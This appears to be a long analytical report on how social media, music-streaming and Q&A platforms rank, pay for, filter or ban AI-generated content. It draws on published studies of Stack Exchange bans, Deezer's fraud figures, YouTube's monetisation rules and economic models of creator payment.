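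LinkedIn could replace the 40% figure with a more informative one by having people who don't know what the software decided rate a random sample of the posts members see each month. This would show how much slop gets through, how many good posts lose reach and whether the posts that take their place are better. Repeating the exercise would also show whether the gains last once authors adapt.

Spotify says in Stereogum's *Spotify Rolls Out AI Persona Badges* (2026) that "no single signal catches slop or spam on its own". Its filter combines listener behaviour, upload patterns, metadata and several outside AI detectors, and also looks for duplicates, very short tracks and networks of spam playlists. An account that uploads 500 tracks in a week looks suspicious whether or not AI made them.

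Spotify adjusted its recommendation system over six months after studying songs that listeners ignored, rejected or skipped, according to EconoTimes' *Spotify Excludes More Than 50 Million Tracks From Recommendations* (2026). Skips are evidence of what listeners want, but they can understate or overstate a song's appeal. People may skip a difficult jazz record because the system recommended it to the wrong audience, and they may leave a bland generated piano track running all afternoon because they have stopped listening.

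Spotify says it has excluded more than 50 million tracks in this way in 2026. Nobody outside the company knows how many plays those tracks used to get, and if almost nobody heard them, excluding them changed little. Spotify has also not said how many human musicians had tracks excluded by mistake.

### Settings that leave the choice to users

In October 2025, Pinterest began letting people adjust how much AI-generated content they see in categories prone to it, such as beauty, art, fashion and home decor. TikTok followed in November with an AI slider in its "Manage Topics" menu, alongside sliders for subjects such as dance. Users can reduce AI-generated content with the slider but not remove it completely (Clarke, 2025, *New TikTok Features Let Users Decide How Much AI Fills Their Feed*). They can also ask for more of it (BusinessGhana, *TikTok will let you choose how much AI generated content*).

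User settings suit AI-generated content because people disagree about how much of it they want to see. Someone who enjoys generated fantasy landscapes can keep them, and someone who wants photographs of real kitchens can choose to see fewer generated images. The platform doesn't have to decide whose taste is better, and a creator whose work is wrongly flagged as AI loses only the viewers who asked to see less AI-generated content.

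The filter only works on content that the platform has identified as AI-generated. TikTok can offer its slider because it requires creators to label AI content, according to MIDiA Research's *The AI-social media dilemma*. If 30 of every 100 videos in a feed are AI-generated and TikTok has identified ten, even the lowest setting can't reduce the other 20. The slider also gives creators another reason to hide AI use, since those who declare it lose viewers who have set the slider low.

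Neither TikTok nor Pinterest appears to have published how many people use these controls or how much the controls change their feeds. Pixiv's little-known filter suggests that low use is a serious risk. Snap, by contrast, gives viewers who like AI videos no way to opt back in. Spotify's rule falls between these approaches, because following an AI persona opts a listener in to that persona alone.

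### Should origin or quality be the trigger?

The best argument for cutting the reach of AI-generated content is that human creators depend on attention, which is limited. On Pixiv, AI images took bookmarks from illustrators, and the most commercial illustrators cut their uploads most. Excluding AI images by default would return some of that attention to illustrators, which an obscure filter did not do. Excluding AI songs would do little for musicians if Apple's figures are typical, because people hardly listen to them.

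MIDiA, a research firm that has promoted AI's potential for online creators, objects that filtering content by origin also reduces the reach of good AI work. It argues that AI features will soon be so common in ordinary software that creators may use them without realising. Evidence from Amazon's book market partly supports this objection, since readers there gained from the wider choice. If Amazon had kept AI-written books out of its recommendations, readers would have lost some of that benefit.

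Wu and colleagues reach a related conclusion in their model, where discouraging AI use lowers average quality if AI work is better than human work. Excluding AI work should have the same effect, at least in the short term and if viewers' reactions fairly measure quality. A platform that excludes AI work because it is usually poor would therefore need to revisit the rule as generators improve.

A quality rule avoids this problem because it only reduces the reach of bad posts, whether people or AI made them. But it may not protect human creators from the volume of AI content. *After One-Click Video* (2026) argues that screening can't stop a flood of content that is good enough to pass.

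Suppose 1,000 people each post one video a day on a site, and 600 of the videos pass a quality check. Generators then add 100,000 videos a day, and the check blocks 90% of them. The remaining 10,000 still outnumber the human videos by almost 17 to 1, so human work makes up less than 6% of what the recommender system can choose from. If the platform also excluded 95% of those 10,000 videos because they were AI-generated, 500 would remain, and the human share would be about 55%.

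*After One-Click Video* also predicts that platforms under this pressure will protect established accounts that already attract advertisers, because they can't risk losing them to a competitor, and that new creators will find it harder to get noticed as a result. The paper gives no measurements of this, but the reasoning is plausible, since a known account is an easy signal of quality when there is too much content to check. The harm would take years to show, as fewer newcomers become established creators.

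Errors and secrecy are drawbacks of both kinds of rule. People notice when a platform deletes their video, but if it stops recommending the video, they see a low view count and can't easily tell whether the software or the audience is responsible. LinkedIn has begun telling authors when members flag their posts as seeming AI-generated, but TechSpot describes this as feedback about readers' reactions, and LinkedIn hasn't explained how it decides that a post is slop.

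Platforms have a fair reason to keep some detection signals secret, because spammers would use a published list to avoid detection. That reason doesn't justify hiding the decision itself, which the Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain to affected users in the EU. Spotify notifies artists whom it badges and lets them appeal, which shows that a company can explain a decision without publishing its detection methods.

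Quality rules are harder to contest because nobody can prove that a post is insightful. Gao and colleagues suggest that platforms publish concrete guidelines on quality and use community ratings to help find low-value AI content. Ratings would spread the judgement across many people but could favour whatever the majority already likes.

The case for an origin rule is strongest in music, where detectors make few errors on fully AI-generated songs, most plays of such songs on Deezer are fraudulent, and listeners can usually still find them by searching. It is weakest for short text, where detection is much less reliable and many people use AI to express their own ideas. If LinkedIn excluded every long post that Pangram's detector classes as fully AI-generated, it would hide about two in five long posts, including useful ones. LinkedIn's focus on generic writing makes more sense for its site,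 though the company has little evidence that it works.

Art and video fall between the two. A site that wants to sustain a community of illustrators has good reason to limit pictures because they are AI-generated, while a site that shows entertaining clips has less reason to limit generated video. Platforms that do both could limit generated work by default, let viewers opt in, and apply the same quality and spam standards to everyone.

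### Companies that also promote AI tools

Most of the companies that restrict AI-generated content also encourage people to make it. Snap keeps videos enhanced or edited with Snapchat's own AI tools eligible for Spotlight, and marks them for viewers. In the year before the rule, Snap made its Imagine Lens free in the United States, launched a tool called Animate It and began paying developers who build AI Clips. Duong (2026), in *Snapchat lowers its standards for monetising content*, found that in April Snap also deleted from its payment rules a ban on earning from formulaic, template-based videos and the only mention of AI tools.

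Exempting its own tools gives Snap an advantage over other companies that make AI editing software, if it treats their output more strictly. Snap knows exactly how people have used its tools, so it can label the results accurately, but that doesn't justify the exemption, because Snap could also exclude those results more accurately than anyone else's. The exemption is therefore a commercial choice, although it is a reasonable one if it covers only edits to footage that a person filmed. Snap's announcement doesn't make clear how it treats a video made entirely with its own tools.

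LinkedIn offered a large "rewrite with AI" button while it was suppressing posts that sounded AI-written. It later removed its "enhance your post" feature, which brought its products closer to its rules, but it still sells AI services to job seekers and advertisers, according to Fast Company Middle East. Tubefilter (2026) credited Spotify in August with having no tool for users to generate public content. By October the company was inviting artists to opt into an AI remix tool, and ROMBO Magazine's *Spotify Cut 50 Million AI Tracks From Recommendations* (2026) noted that it was tightening its recommendations while expanding its own AI products.

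In September 2025 Meta launched Vibes, a feed for making and sharing short AI-generated videos. Excluding AI videos from Instagram's recommendations by default would conflict with promoting them on Vibes. Meta's choice to penalise missing labels rather than AI-generated content itself suits its interests, although it is also a defensible way to encourage honesty.

AI tools can bring a platform subscriptions and more posts, but a tiresome feed drives away users and, in time, advertisers. Hutchinson concludes that social platforms overestimated how much their audiences wanted AI features. LinkedIn's decision to withdraw one of its own AI tools suggests that the risk of losing users can sometimes outweigh the benefits.

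Deezer has the opposite conflict of interest. It promotes no music generator of its own and has sold access to its detector since January 2026, so it benefits when other companies believe that AI music is a growing threat that detection keeps under control. Its figures may be accurate, but it has a commercial reason to credit itself for AI music's low share of streams.

Outside researchers could test whether platforms favour their own tools by filming one clip, editing it the same way with Snapchat's AI and a competitor's, and posting both versions from many similar new accounts. If Spotlight consistently gave the Snapchat version more views, the rule would protect Snap's products as well as human creativity. The same method would show whether adding two seconds of real footage gets a generated video back into the feed.

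## How payment rules and takedowns change what is uploaded

Ranking rules can't stop people who use software to play their own AI-generated songs, but refusing to pay for the fake plays can make this fraud unprofitable. Payment rules do little, however, about uploaders who earn money elsewhere. Deezer pays nothing for plays it identifies as fake, yet the number of AI-generated tracks it receives each day has grown about ninefold since January 2025.

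### Advertising shares and royalty pools

Video sites mostly pay creators a share of the advertising revenue that the creators' own videos earn. If a video brings in $100 and the platform keeps 45%, the creator gets $55, however many other videos people upload that day. Bulk AI content hurts other creators only indirectly under this system, by drawing away viewers or advertisers.

Most music services keep a fixed part of their subscription income and put the rest in a pool, which they divide in proportion to streams, a method known as pro-rata. An artist with 2% of all streams gets 2% of the pool, so extra streams for one artist reduce what everyone else earns.

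Creative Bloq's *If Apple and Spotify are cracking down on AI slop* argues that music services have been stricter than YouTube because YouTube can sell advertising on a mediocre AI video without taking money from a better one. Some platforms have also paid video creators from a fixed fund, however, so this explanation is only partly right. *After One-Click Video* cites a well-known creator who reported in 2022 that his pay had fallen from about 5 cents to 2.5 cents per thousand views as more people joined the fund. This was before AI video was common, and cheap generated clips would reduce pay per view much faster.

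### What fake streams cost other musicians

Suppose 1,000 people each pay a music service $10 a month and play 500 songs. The service keeps 30% of the revenue. A fraudster then opens ten accounts at the same price and has software play his AI-generated songs 5,000 times a month on each.

| | Without fraud | With fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Royalty pool | $7,000 | $7,070 |
| Total streams | 500,000 | 550,000 |
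| Income of a musician with 10,000 real streams | $140 | $128.55 |
| Fraudster's profit after paying for the accounts | – | $542.73 |

The musician has lost 8% of her income without losing a single listener. Together, the real artists lose about $573.

AI makes the scheme harder to spot. 50,000 fake plays of one unknown song would stand out, but spread over 1,000 generated songs they come to only 50 each. US prosecutors charged the musician Michael Smith over a much larger version in September 2024. According to court documents cited in *Fraud-Proof Revenue Division on Subscription Platforms* (Ghosh, Neoh and colleagues, 2025), Smith used hundreds of thousands of AI songs and more than a thousand automated accounts, and collected over $10 million in royalties.

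Removing fake streams from the pool stops the loss only if the service finds most of them. If the service misses about one fake stream in seven, the fraudster in the example still breaks even.

### Could a different formula stop the fraud?

Under a user-centric rule, each subscriber's money goes only to the artists that subscriber plays. A fake account that costs $10 a month can then return at most $7 to its owner, however many songs it plays. The ten accounts would lose at least $30 a month in total.

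The drawback is that streams earn very unequal amounts. Someone who plays one song a month would send its artist $7, while someone who plays 1,000 would send 0.7 cents for each. Ghosh and colleagues prove that any rule that makes fake accounts unprofitable can produce such extreme gaps. They propose a compromise that takes a larger commission from people who listen little. On the listening histories of about 583,000 people, it gave more even pay per stream than the other fraud-proof rules they tested. All these rules assume that the fraudster pays for the accounts, so they offer less protection against stolen ones. They also do nothing about AI songs that real people choose to play.

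*On click-fraud under pro-rata revenue sharing rule* (Yu, 2026) defends the pro-rata pool. A fake account is profitable for a small artist only if it plays more songs than the average subscriber by a margin of (δ − β) ÷ β, where δ is the cost of the account and β is the part of a subscription that goes to artists. In the example, δ is 10, β is 7 and the average subscriber plays 500 songs a month, so the margin is 43% and a fake account has to play more than about 714 songs a month. A service that caught every fake account above that level would remove the incentive to cheat. But 714 songs a month is about 24 a day, which many real listeners exceed, so the service would need evidence beyond the number of plays.

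Yu also proves that fraud has a limit, because each fake stream lowers the value of the next one. But with 5,000 plays per account, the limit is about 20 fake streams for every real one, and the real musicians in the example would then share $1,000 instead of $7,000.

Spotify instead pays royalties only on tracks that have had at least 1,000 streams in the past year, under a policy it announced in late 2023. Yu argues that a low threshold doesn't deter fraud and that a slightly higher one can increase it, because cheats buy just enough plays to qualify. The fraudster in the example produces 600,000 fake streams a year, enough to qualify 600 tracks. But the threshold prevents him from earning royalties by spreading those plays over tens of thousands of songs.

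### Deezer's payment and takedown rules

Deezer found that up to 85% of the streams of fully AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, compared with 8% of streams across its whole catalogue. Deezer excludes the fraudulent streams it detects from royalty payments, whether or not AI made the track.

AI music accounts for only 1% to 3% of streams. By the percentages above, fake plays of AI tracks therefore make up 0.85% to 2.55% of all streams, while fake plays of all tracks make up 8%. At least two-thirds of the streaming fraud on Deezer seems to involve other tracks, so removing every known AI track would leave most of the fraud in place. Some of those other tracks may be AI tracks that Deezer's detector missed.

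Excluding fake plays from royalties still protects most of the money that AI tracks would otherwise take. If every stream earned the same, AI tracks would receive up to $3 of every $100 in royalties without the rule and up to about 50 cents with it, assuming 85% of their plays are still fake.

Deezer continues to pay for genuine plays of AI music. Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud* reports that the company pays no royalties on any AI track it detects, but Deezer's own announcements limit this to fraudulent streams and describe wider demonetisation as a possible future step. TIDAL, a smaller rival, has stopped paying royalties on all AI tracks, according to Creative Bloq. TIDAL's policy also removes income from people who make AI songs that listeners like, and it makes detector mistakes more harmful, since a wrongly flagged musician loses everything the track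 earns on TIDAL.

Some of the listening is genuine. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that nearly 57% of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026 already had a fully AI-generated track in their playlists, yet 74% of streaming users in the accompanying survey thought they had none. A single track was enough to be counted, and people who move to Deezer may not be typical listeners, so the 57% figure is better evidence of how widely AI songs have spread than of how much people play them.

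In July 2026 Deezer went further and said it would take down AI tracks used for fraud and those that nobody has streamed for at least six months. Deleting unplayed tracks saves no royalties, since they earn none, but it limits clutter. At 90,000 new tracks a day, about 16 million could pile up before the oldest reached six months. If nobody played any of them, the total would then level off. The six-month rule is easy to get round, because a single play every few months keeps a track in the catalogue.

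### Why uploads kept rising

*Dream machine* (2026) cites this table's figures for November 2025 and April 2026, and Music In Africa gives the January 2026 figure. The rest come from Deezer's announcements.

| Month | AI-generated tracks received per day | Share of all new tracks |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | about 10% |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | not given |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% |
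| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% |
| June 2026 | 90,000 | over 50% at peak |
| October 2026 | nearly 90,000 | over 50% on peak days |

The October figure, reported in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), is worded almost identically to July's, so Deezer may have repeated the June number. The figure therefore may not show that the takedown rule stopped the growth.

Better detection may explain part of the earlier rise. Deezer says it detected over 42 million AI tracks between January 2025 and August 2026, including 13.4 million in 2025. That leaves nearly 29 million for the first eight months of 2026, or almost 118,000 a day, well above any daily figure it has published. The total may include older tracks that an improved detector recognised later. Better detection doesn't explain the whole rise, though, since a ninefold increase is too large and AI music tools have become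 much easier to use.

The rule also changes the rewards only on Deezer. A distributor can send the same track to Deezer, Spotify, Apple Music and others, so an uploader who hopes to earn money on the larger services has no reason to leave Deezer out. Smith's scheme ran on Amazon Music, Apple Music, Spotify and YouTube Music. Even on Deezer, an uploader whose track is deleted can generate another for almost nothing. Losing an account or distributor would be much harder to recover from than losing a song, but Deezer mentions changes to its supplier policy only as a possible future action.

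Deezer's data don't establish its claim that AI tracks are evidently uploaded mainly for fraud. The 85% figure describes streams, and a small number of heavily manipulated tracks could produce most of them. Many of the other tracks may come from hobbyists or people hoping for a hit, and refusing to pay for fake plays gives them no reason to stop.

### YouTube's rule against mass production

YouTube restricts payment for repetitive channels. In July 2025 it renamed its "repetitious content" rule "inauthentic content" and made clear that this included mass-produced videos. In July 2026 it changed the name again, to "Generic or Repetitive Content", and described two further categories that can't earn money: manipulative or shocking material, such as a series about animals in peril, and AI-generated personas that pose as experts on subjects like health, finance, law or politics.

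YouTube's policy page allows a series to reuse characters if each episode has a distinct story, but not if the characters repeatedly face the same situation with the same outcome. Creators can earn money from AI-animated characters they invented, but not from AI videos that follow a generic template, seem mass-produced and add nothing of the creator's own. The rule also covers repetitive slideshows made by hand. The Desk (2026) reports that a YouTube executive said channels built on distressing footage can lose their earnings whether or not they used AI.

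YouTube told Tubefilter, for *YouTube clarifies that creators can't monetize "generic or repetitive content"* (2026), that its rules had not changed, but the wording had. The June version of YouTube's page accepted a channel if the average viewer could clearly tell its videos apart. The newer version also expects each video to offer "creative, educational, or other value", which is harder to meet and harder to apply consistently.

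Reviewers can't watch every video, so they may concentrate on a channel's main theme, its newest and most viewed videos, and those that take up most of its watch time. If they find a violation, the whole channel can lose its income. This penalty suits AI slop because each video earns little. A channel that posts 1,000 clips a month, each earning 50 cents on average, would lose 50 cents if one clip stopped earning and $500 a month if the whole channel did.

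The channel-wide penalty is weaker if the channel's owner can start again on another channel. YouTube forbids creators from using other channels to get round a suspension, but people can buy established accounts. *Chameleon Channels* (2025) studied channels that people had bought on Fameswap, a marketplace for social media accounts, and switched to different content. AI use significantly predicted this switch. The study found that most channels kept growing and that neither YouTube nor the viewers seemed to notice the change.

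### Sixteen channels and the creators without faces

*YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the 16 channels YouTube terminated in January 2026 had 4.7 billion views in total. That is an average of almost 300 million each, so YouTube acted long after the channels had become popular. At a hypothetical 50 cents per thousand views, they would together have already earned over $2 million. YouTube can withhold unpaid earnings and recover some past ones, but it has not said how much it recovered from these channels.

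There is also no evidence that the terminations reduced slop. People upload more than 20 million videos to YouTube every day, by Tubefilter's count, and other channels could have picked up the audience of the 16 terminated channels. Someone could test this by taking a random sample of the most viewed new videos each month, before and after a round of terminations, and classifying each video as slop or not.

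YouTube has also begun asking viewers to rate videos for AI slop on a five-point scale. The ratings could help it find repetitive channels sooner, and they are relevant to a rule about whether videos feel interchangeable, but they are much weaker evidence of how someone made a video. Viewers could rate a documentary with a flat narrator and stock footage as slop even if one person spent a month making it. Constantin also reports concerns that Google might use the answers to train its own video models.

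Human creators who never appear on screen say the clean-up already harms them. Many of these "faceless" creators narrate history or explain software over pictures, and they complain that YouTube now favours videos with a visible host. Their complaint is partly about reach, and nobody has published a count of how many of them have lost views or income.

YouTube's separate rule on reused material makes it easier for creators who show their faces to qualify for payment. YouTube may remove payment from an entire channel if it can't clearly tell that the owner made the content. It accepts material from other sources if the creator is visible or explains what they added, so faceless creators have to show their contribution through commentary. Letting creators submit scripts, project files or recordings privately would give faceless ones another way to prove their work.

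### Paying a bonus for what earns well

YouTube's rule depends on reviewers who can recognise originality. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) studies a scheme in which a platform pays a fixed bonus for every post whose ordinary revenue passes a threshold. This scheme needs neither reviewers nor an AI detector.

The model covers variations on one theme, such as pictures of a dog playing with a tennis ball. Creators and viewers have the same spread of tastes, and each creator makes at most one picture. Working by hand costs money and produces a picture in the creator's own taste. Using AI is free but produces a random picture from whatever the generator tends to make. The creator's revenue is

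(1 − γ) × (*p* ÷ *q*)^α

where γ is the platform's share, *p* is the demand for that kind of picture, *q* is the supply, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much scarcity is worth. If demand for Shiba Inus is four times the supply and α is 0.5, a Shiba Inu picture earns twice the normal amount.

Chaimanowong proves that no creator strictly prefers to work by hand under any bonus of this kind. Suppose the creators who like Shiba Inus did prefer it. They would all draw Shiba Inus, so supply would at least match demand and those pictures would earn no more than normal. Any scarcer kind would earn more and qualify for at least the same bonus, so its creators would work by hand too, until no kind was scarce. But then every picture would earn the same, and creators would make more profit from a free picture than from one that cost money to make.

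Some creators still work by hand in the kinds of picture that the generator neglects, where they can do equally well with or without it.

In the basic case, the mix of pictures matched viewers' tastes exactly before AI. Chaimanowong also proves that no threshold bonus can achieve this match once AI is available, unless the generator already reproduces those tastes perfectly. A larger bonus can bring the mix as close as the platform likes, but the cost rises and some AI pictures always remain.

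Both results depend on the strong assumptions that AI costs nothing, everyone can use it, handmade work costs everyone the same, and viewers don't care how a picture was made. An illustrator who enjoys drawing, or whose fans pay for pictures she draws herself, could well prefer to work by hand. The model also covers only one period, so nobody builds up a reputation.

The best bonus can still improve on paying nothing. In one example, viewers divide evenly between a common style and a neglected one, and the platform keeps 85% of revenue. The paper's equations give these results, with arrows running from no bonus to the most profitable one:

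| Share of the generator's output in the neglected style | Handmade pictures | Neglected style's share of all pictures (viewers want 50%) | Platform profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% → 20% | 14% → 28% | +2.4% |
| 15% | 0% → 14% | 15% → 27% | +1.6% |
| 20% | 0% → 0% | 20% → 20% | no change |

In the first row, the bonus covers about 60% of the cost of working by hand. Roughly 29% of the bonus money goes to AI pictures in the neglected style, because the platform can't tell them from handmade ones. In the last row, the generator serves the neglected viewers well enough that the platform does best by paying no bonus, and nobody works by hand.

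The gains are larger over time if each new generator learns from the pictures the last one left on the site. In a simulation of ten rounds without bonuses, the pictures drifted towards a middle style that few viewers wanted. The best bonus scheme that Chaimanowong tried raised total profit by 7.7% and kept the pictures close to viewers' tastes.

These examples assume that the platform keeps 85% or 90% of revenue, but Chaimanowong puts the typical share at Meta or YouTube at about 30% to 45%. At 45%, the same equations make the best bonus zero in every row of the table, because the platform would receive too little of the extra revenue to recover the cost of the bonuses. A platform with ordinary commission rates might need another reason to pay them, such as keeping its best creators from leaving.

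The limit of one picture per person matters even more for slop. The clip described earlier costs five cents to make and has a one in a thousand chance of earning $500. If the platform added a $300 bonus for every video that earned at least $400, each clip would earn another 30 cents on average. Someone who posts thousands would collect the bonus regularly, so a scheme meant to reward human work could attract more bulk uploads. It would need to limit how many posts an account can enter.

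Paying creators can also support their incomes without keeping them active. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a marketplace that sells both creators' work and AI images trained on it. If the marketplace doesn't pay for training data, it has to let the weaker creator sell enough that they don't leave and take their data with them. If it does pay, creators earn more, but it can raise the price of human work until the weaker creator sells nothing and earns only the data payments.

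### Which uploaders each rule affects

Payment rules and ranking rules work on different motives, as long as the platform detects the content.

| Why someone uploads AI-generated content | Effect of withholding payment | Effect of reducing reach |
|---|---|---|
| Royalties from fake plays | Can make the scheme unprofitable | Almost none |
| Advertising revenue from real viewers | Removes the income | Removes most of the income |
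| Selling supplements, courses or scams | None on sales | Fewer buyers |
| Political influence | None | Fewer people see it |
| Building up a channel to sell | Lowers its value | Slows its growth |
| Fun, or a song for a friend | None | Little |

Ending payment and excluding clips from recommendations have the most similar effects on slop producers who live on advertising, but the effects differ for anyone with a second source of income. If a clip that costs five cents to make also earns an average of 20 cents from a link to a supplement shop, it still makes a profit of 15 cents after the platform stops paying for it. Excluding it from recommendations would reduce both its advertising income and its sales. Motives other than advertising income may be common among traded accounts, since *Chameleon Channels* found that 53% of the Fameswap channels posted potentially deceptive ideological or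 financial content.

Removing fake streams from a royalty pool returns money to human musicians even if listeners don't change what they play. When a video site stops paying a slop channel, it doesn't automatically pay anyone else more, and the channel's videos still compete for viewers unless the site also limits their reach.

Withholding payment and lowering a post's ranking have little effect on someone who buys an account with a large following and uses it to sell things, because the followers may still see the posts and the money comes from outside the platform. They also have little effect on scammers who send people to a video through private messages, or on hobbyists, who want neither income nor a large audience. Although each hobbyist does little harm, a million of them can fill an art site's search results with generated pictures, and the only tools left to the site are filters,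 upload limits and removal.

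## Bans and separate spaces for AI-generated work

Some sites ban AI-generated work, and others accept it but keep it apart from human work. Researchers have compared sites that banned AI with similar ones that didn't, so the evidence on bans is better than the evidence on most other policies. Artists posted a little more after a ban, while results from question-and-answer sites conflict. Most of the evidence covers a few months in 2022 and 2023, when AI models were much weaker than they are now.

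### Stack Exchange after ChatGPT

Stack Exchange is a network of nearly 180 volunteer-moderated question-and-answer forums on subjects from programming to the arts. Its best-known forum, Stack Overflow, banned AI-generated answers within a week of ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, and 18 forums had bans by April 2023. Moderators used detection software and their own judgement to look for AI-generated answers, removed those they found and suspended some of the users who posted them.

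Wang and Zheng (2024), in *Can Banning AI-generated Content Save User-Generated Q&A Platforms?*, found that bans on AI-generated content harmed the forums that adopted them. They used forums without a ban to estimate what would have happened on the others without one. Compared with that estimate, forums with a ban had fewer questions and answers, fewer resolved questions, and lower-quality questions and answers.

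Removing below-average AI answers from a forum can lower the average quality of its answers if people replace them with worse ones. Suppose a forum has 90 human answers that average 6 out of 10 and ten AI answers that average 4, or 5.8 overall. Removing the AI answers raises the average to 6. If people then add eight hasty answers that average 2, it drops to about 5.7. Wang and Zheng argue that something like this happened, and that the weaker answers then discouraged people from asking good questions.

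Ma, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities*, found more mixed effects. They compared 15 forums that had banned AI with 85 similar ones that had not, week by week from ChatGPT's release to 8 April 2023. After a ban, the number of questions rose by about 13% and the number of answers per question did not change, but people waited longer for a good answer. Askers on Stack Exchange can mark one answer as accepted, and the share of questions with an accepted answer within eight hours fell by 3.3 percentage points, from about 17%.

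Forums on science and technology showed no significant change. On non-technical forums, which cover subjects such as culture and the arts, questions rose by about 25% and the share with a quickly accepted answer fell by 6.7 percentage points, from about 20%. When Ma and colleagues used a method better suited to bans that start on different dates, the effects across all forums were no longer statistically significant, but the effects on non-technical forums remained.

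### Why the studies disagree

The two papers have no authors in common, but both use data from Stack Exchange. Their results probably differ partly because of Stack Overflow, which Ma and colleagues say dominates the forums that Wang and Zheng studied. Ma and colleagues' sample can't have included Stack Overflow, because the busiest forum in it received about 525 questions in a week, and Stack Overflow received several times that many every day. They also gave each forum equal weight, so a small hobby forum counted as much as a large technical one.

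The two papers' results for technical forums also conflict less than they appear to, because Ma and colleagues' estimate is imprecise enough to be compatible with a fall in questions of up to about 9%. Both papers found that a ban reduced the number of questions resolved, or at least the number resolved quickly.

In a third study, *Unraveling the Impact*, Borwankar, Khern-am-nuai and Kannan compared Stack Overflow with AskProgramming, a programming community on Reddit. After the ban, answers on Stack Overflow became longer and more complex and received more upvotes, but people posted fewer questions and answers, and there seemed to be fewer first-time contributors.

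| Study | Comparison | Questions after the ban | Answers after the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Zheng | Forums with a ban, against an estimate based on those without | Fewer, of lower quality, and fewer resolved | Fewer, of lower quality |
| Ma and colleagues | 15 forums with a ban, 85 without | 13% more | Same number per question, but slower to satisfy the asker |
| Borwankar and colleagues | Stack Overflow, against AskProgramming | Fewer | Fewer, but longer and with more upvotes |

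Stack Overflow's ban began only days after ChatGPT appeared, so their effects are hard to separate. *New study reveals impact of ChatGPT on public knowledge sharing* (Institute for New Economic Thinking, Oxford) reports that activity on Stack Overflow fell by 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release, relative to similar sites whose users had restricted access to it. *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (Boston University, 2025) reports that Burtch, Lee and Chen found no such decline in Reddit's developer communities. Stack Overflow would therefore probably have shrunk relative to Reddit's AskProgramming even without a ban.

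ChatGPT could also explain the improvement in answers, since people may take their easy questions to a chatbot and leave the site with questions that need longer answers. *Stack Overflow Is Not Dead Yet* (2025) found that questions and answers on Stack Overflow became longer after ChatGPT's release, and that questions became harder. But Borwankar and colleagues ran an experiment with 440 people, which suggested that contributors try to show more knowledge when a site restricts AI content. They also checked their results against Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT. Stack Overflow's ban probably explains some of the change in answers, but its effect on the number of posts is much less certain.

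### Why good answers took longer

Ma and colleagues ran a detector on 230,000 answers, and it rated 3.6% of them more than 90% likely to be AI-generated. That share fell sharply on forums with a ban and rose slightly on the rest, so the bans reduced AI answers without eliminating them.

These numbers are too small for the missing AI answers alone to explain the delay. The forums received roughly one answer per question, so 100 questions drew about four AI answers. Even if a ban had removed all four, and askers would have accepted them all within eight hours, the share of questions resolved that quickly would have fallen by about four points, but it fell by 6.7 points on the non-technical forums. The detector may have missed many AI answers, but people must also have changed what they posted.

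Ma and colleagues found that after a ban on non-technical forums, questions and answers became longer, more subjective and more concerned with people and relationships. More of the people asking and answering were experienced users. A question about how to apologise to a colleague takes longer to answer well than one about a grammar rule, so part of the delay in answers may reflect better use of the forum.

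Ma and colleagues also tested whether a ban's effects depended on how well AI could answer a forum's questions. They put 1,612 old questions to ChatGPT, and two people scored its replies against the accepted answers. On forums where ChatGPT scored poorly, questions rose by about 25% after a ban and the speed of resolution barely changed. On forums where it scored well, the number of questions hardly rose, and the share resolved quickly fell by 5.1 percentage points.

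If that pattern still holds in 2026, bans would slow down answers on more forums without attracting many more questions, because models now give reliable answers on far more subjects than ChatGPT did in early 2023.

Ma and colleagues have weaker evidence for their other explanation, that people value contact with other humans. They report that questions increased on forums with more socially oriented questions but not on the rest. However, the estimated increase was 12% on the social forums and 15% on the others, and only the first is statistically significant because the second estimate is less precise. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the social forums gained more.

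### Lofter's generator and Graffiti Kingdom's ban

Two Chinese art sites made opposite decisions about AI-generated art within two weeks. On 22 February 2023 Graffiti Kingdom, a site for illustrators, banned AI-generated artwork and said it would review earlier uploads. On 6 March Lofter, a broader creative site, opened a "Profile Picture Generator" that made images from written prompts. Fu, Ghose and Huang, in *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior*, studied what artists on both sites did next.

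They compared creators with people who had joined the same site a few months earlier, at the same point in their membership, because many people post a lot when they join a site and then lose interest. For example, an artist in her tenth month on Lofter when the generator appeared would be compared with artists who had joined three to seven months before her, during their own tenth to twelfth months. The comparison covered 140,061 creators on Lofter and 24,178 on Graffiti Kingdom.

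| Change in months one, two and three | Lofter, after launching a generator | Graffiti Kingdom, after banning AI art |
|---|---|---|
| Share of creators who posted anything | −2.8, −6.5 and −6.6 percentage points | +1.6, +1.4 and +0.9 percentage points |
| Number of works | −23%, −45% and −44% | +19%, +13% and −7% |

The fall on Lofter was large by either measure. Marketing Science Institute's *Adopt AI Too Fast, Lose Your Best Creators* (2026), a summary of the research, puts it at more than 15%, using the researchers' main measure, which gives less weight to the most prolific posters. The effect on Graffiti Kingdom was much smaller, and the figures for the number of works there are imprecise. The last one is not statistically different from zero. Activity there rose even though the site was removing AI images, so human artists probably increased their posting by slightly more than the table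 shows.

It is unclear how long the increase on Graffiti Kingdom lasted. According to the Marketing Science Institute, it disappeared after about two months. In the published paper, a version of the analysis with a different comparison group showed a gain of 2% to 3% in each of the first six months. Lofter's decline persisted for six months in both accounts.

Lofter took the generator offline on 8 March, two days after launching it, and apologised to creators twice that month. Fu, Ghose and Huang conclude that artists were responding to what the launch signalled about their future on the site, since they were still posting less after the tool was gone. Only 7% of artists' complaints concerned the tool itself, and the rest were about the platform or AI in general. Artists mainly feared that AI would replace them, produce poor work and infringe copyright.

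A stance is a reasonable explanation for the decline, though complaints about AI in general could also reflect the wider argument about AI art at the time. The comparison group had reached the same stage of membership months earlier, so the comparison would count anything else that upset Chinese artists in March 2023 as an effect of the generator. Graffiti Kingdom's small rise in the same weeks makes a general slump less likely.

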